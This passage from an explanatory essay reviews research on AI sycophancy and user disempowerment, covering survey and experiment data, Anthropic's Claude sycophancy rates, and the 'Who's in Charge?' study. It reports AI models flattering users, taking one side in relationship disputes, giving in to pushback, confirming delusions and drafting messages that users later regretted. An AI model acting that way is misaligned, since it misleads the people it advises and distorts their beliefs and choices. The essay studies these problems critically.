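The experiment still compares an AI that objects with one that agrees, much as the Vesela survey does, but it assigned people to one or the other at random. It shows that an objection from an AI can change how people judge their own conduct, but not that they reasoned better. People may have accepted whatever the AI said, believing they were right when it approved and wrong when it disapproved. If so, an AI that criticised someone who had done nothing wrong would mislead them just as easily.

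In the live conversations, participants rated the approving AI's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. The 53% figure therefore probably leaves out many people whom an AI had flattered, because it came from a question about times when AI was no help.

### How often AI goes along with people

Cheng and colleagues compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed people's actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on posts selected because Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. The human figure is 0% because of how the posts were selected.

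Maier and colleagues point out that most of this human advice came from Reddit, where people expect an argument. In their own experiment, human advisers had nearly the same instructions as the AI and talked with people from the same pool of participants. The AI still affirmed what people were doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. Both rarely challenged anyone outright (0% for the AI and 3% for the humans).

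Anthropic reports a much lower rate for Claude, with sycophantic behaviour in 9% of guidance conversations. The rates differ at least partly because Maier and colleagues counted any affirmation, while Anthropic counted only excessive agreement or praise. If an AI told someone with chest pain that they were right to call a doctor, only Maier and colleagues would count it.

Sycophancy appeared in 25% of conversations about relationships. Only conversations about spirituality had a higher rate, at 38%. Relationship conversations made up only 12% of guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. The AI gets only one side of a quarrel. Common failures included agreeing that an absent partner was at fault and helping people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

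Users can also pressure an AI into agreeing with them. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people pushed back against what it had said, compared with 9% where they didn't. People pushed back most often about relationships, in 21% of conversations on that subject. Someone who remembers a chatbot agreeing with them may have argued it into doing so.

Anthropic used these patterns to create training examples for its next models. It then gave the models real conversations in which earlier versions had already flattered the user. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Other parts of the training had changed too, so Anthropic can't say how much the new examples contributed. Its later study of wellbeing found that, by September, clearly sycophantic replies appeared in no more than 1% of respondents' conversations. Daily Claude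 users may therefore have less reason for the Vesela complaint than they had in the spring, although it is unclear which chatbots the Vesela respondents used.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Flattery is one of several ways an AI might weaken someone's control over a decision. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for these in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values.

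They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could convince the person that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort their beliefs. It could pressure them into putting the local economy before nature when they don't hold that view, which would distort their value judgement. Or it could misstate their position in a public comment it writes for them, which would distort their action.

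A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for distortion. They had another AI model grade that potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. They also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as users expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

| What the AI could distort | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
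|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues use 100 million conversations a day as an illustration, and at that volume about 76,000 conversations a day would still be affected.

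About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Moderate cases include users regularly asking the AI "what should I do" about significant decisions, or asking it whether they are a good person. Some of the 70% of Vesela respondents who involve AI in personal decisions probably use it this way.

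These rates are approximate. More than 95% of the AI's grades were within one level of a human's grade, but that is a loose test when there are only four levels. A grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human grade except "severe". The estimates of actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret taking an AI's advice may never tell the AI.

Under these definitions, having an AI write an apology to a sister would count as disempowerment if the apology didn't express what the sender thinks. Losing the ability to write one would count only if the person needed that ability to act on their values. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which people sent partners, relatives or others messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and later regretted it. Some said "it wasn't me" or wished they had listened to their own intuition.

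Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, interactions with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average where there were signs that people had acted or made value judgements against their own values, but above average where people had adopted a false belief, perhaps because they still believed it.

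The data don't quite show that people like such advice at first and regret it once they act on it, because nobody rated the same conversation before and after acting. Sharma and colleagues also used regret as one of the signs of distorted actions and value judgements, so low ratings for those conversations are almost guaranteed. People who acted on an AI's script and were pleased with the result would not appear in that group.

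### Wanting help and liking agreement

Lagonsin reports that 63% of Vesela respondents wanted help thinking a decision through, but not instructions. Yet Cheng and colleagues' participants gave better ratings to an AI that took their side. Both can be true of the same person, because an AI can flatter someone without giving instructions, for example by saying, "You've thought about this carefully, and your instincts are good." An AI that talked like this through a whole conversation might satisfy many of the 63%.

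People may also mistake agreement for honesty. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the flattering AI as objective, fair or honest. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, people noticed that the AI agreed with them more than human advisers did, but they thought advisers were less manipulative the more those advisers agreed with them. Someone who wants an impartial opinion can therefore believe that a flattering chatbot has given them one.

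The timing of the questions also matters. Gray Sky AI asked about a general preference, which people could consider calmly, while Cheng and colleagues asked for ratings just after an AI had approved or disapproved of something the person had done. A novelist who sincerely wants honest criticism may still, just after hearing readers' reactions, prefer the reader who loved the draft.

In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) surveyed US adults who use AI chatbots and found that 39% felt they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers and 22% had felt manipulated. Most users were still positive overall, and the benefits they reported included better advice than family or friends might have given.

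The preference for flattery is also modest. In the live conversations, the approving AI's average quality rating was 0.46 points higher than the disapproving AI's. The confidence interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had talked to the approving AI would therefore give the higher rating only about 59% of the time, so many people evidently valued the criticism.

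What the 63% said is therefore poor evidence about which AI they would keep using, though none of this shows that they were insincere or that people secretly want flattery. An AI that asks questions in guided dialogue might satisfy the wish for help without instructions, but it would still have to tell some people that they were wrong.

Companies that train AI on users' immediate reactions could end up rewarding flattery. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that developers use to score possible replies during training. They used 360 invented conversations designed to prompt an AI to take over the user's judgement. Users seem to like replies that do this, but choosing the replies the model scored highest did not make them much more or less common.

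### Asking other people

A person who doesn't ask an AI about a decision may ask a friend. Zhao and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of what happens when AI is unavailable. In it, 625 ChatGPT users gave up AI for either fourteen days or one. The fourteen-day group became less lonely, saw more people and reported more social support, but their mood was not significantly better. The effect on loneliness was small, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness.

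Some participants turned to other people for things they would normally have asked AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues. This came up in 7.7% of the fourteen-day group's written answers about their social lives, or around 20 people if everyone who completed the final survey answered. Zhao and colleagues did not compare these answers with the one-day group's, so the experiment does not establish how much giving up AI increased requests for help. In 42% of the answers, people reported little or no change in their social lives.

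Participants knew how long they were supposed to avoid AI, and those who expected the break to make them more sociable may have tried harder to see people. The fourteen-day group could earn an $80 bonus for avoiding AI, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. This may be why fewer of the fourteen-day group dropped out before the final survey (14% against 26%). Zhao and colleagues adjusted for missing answers, but this can't fully account for people who left for reasons the researchers did not measure.

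People who had used ChatGPT for longer showed a larger reduction in loneliness, but how long they normally used it each day made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes a bigger part of people's routines over the years. Someone who has taken every dilemma to a chatbot since 2023 might therefore notice its absence more than someone who began last month, even if both now use it for an hour a day.

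Zhao and colleagues did not test how well anyone reasoned or decided, so their experiment does not show whether judgement changed. Two weeks after it ended, the fourteen-day group reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives, by about 0.18 standard deviations each, though neither difference had been significant when the fourteen days ended. These are feelings about ability, like the Vesela respondents' sense of being sharper, and people can feel more capable after asking friends for advice even if the advice was bad.
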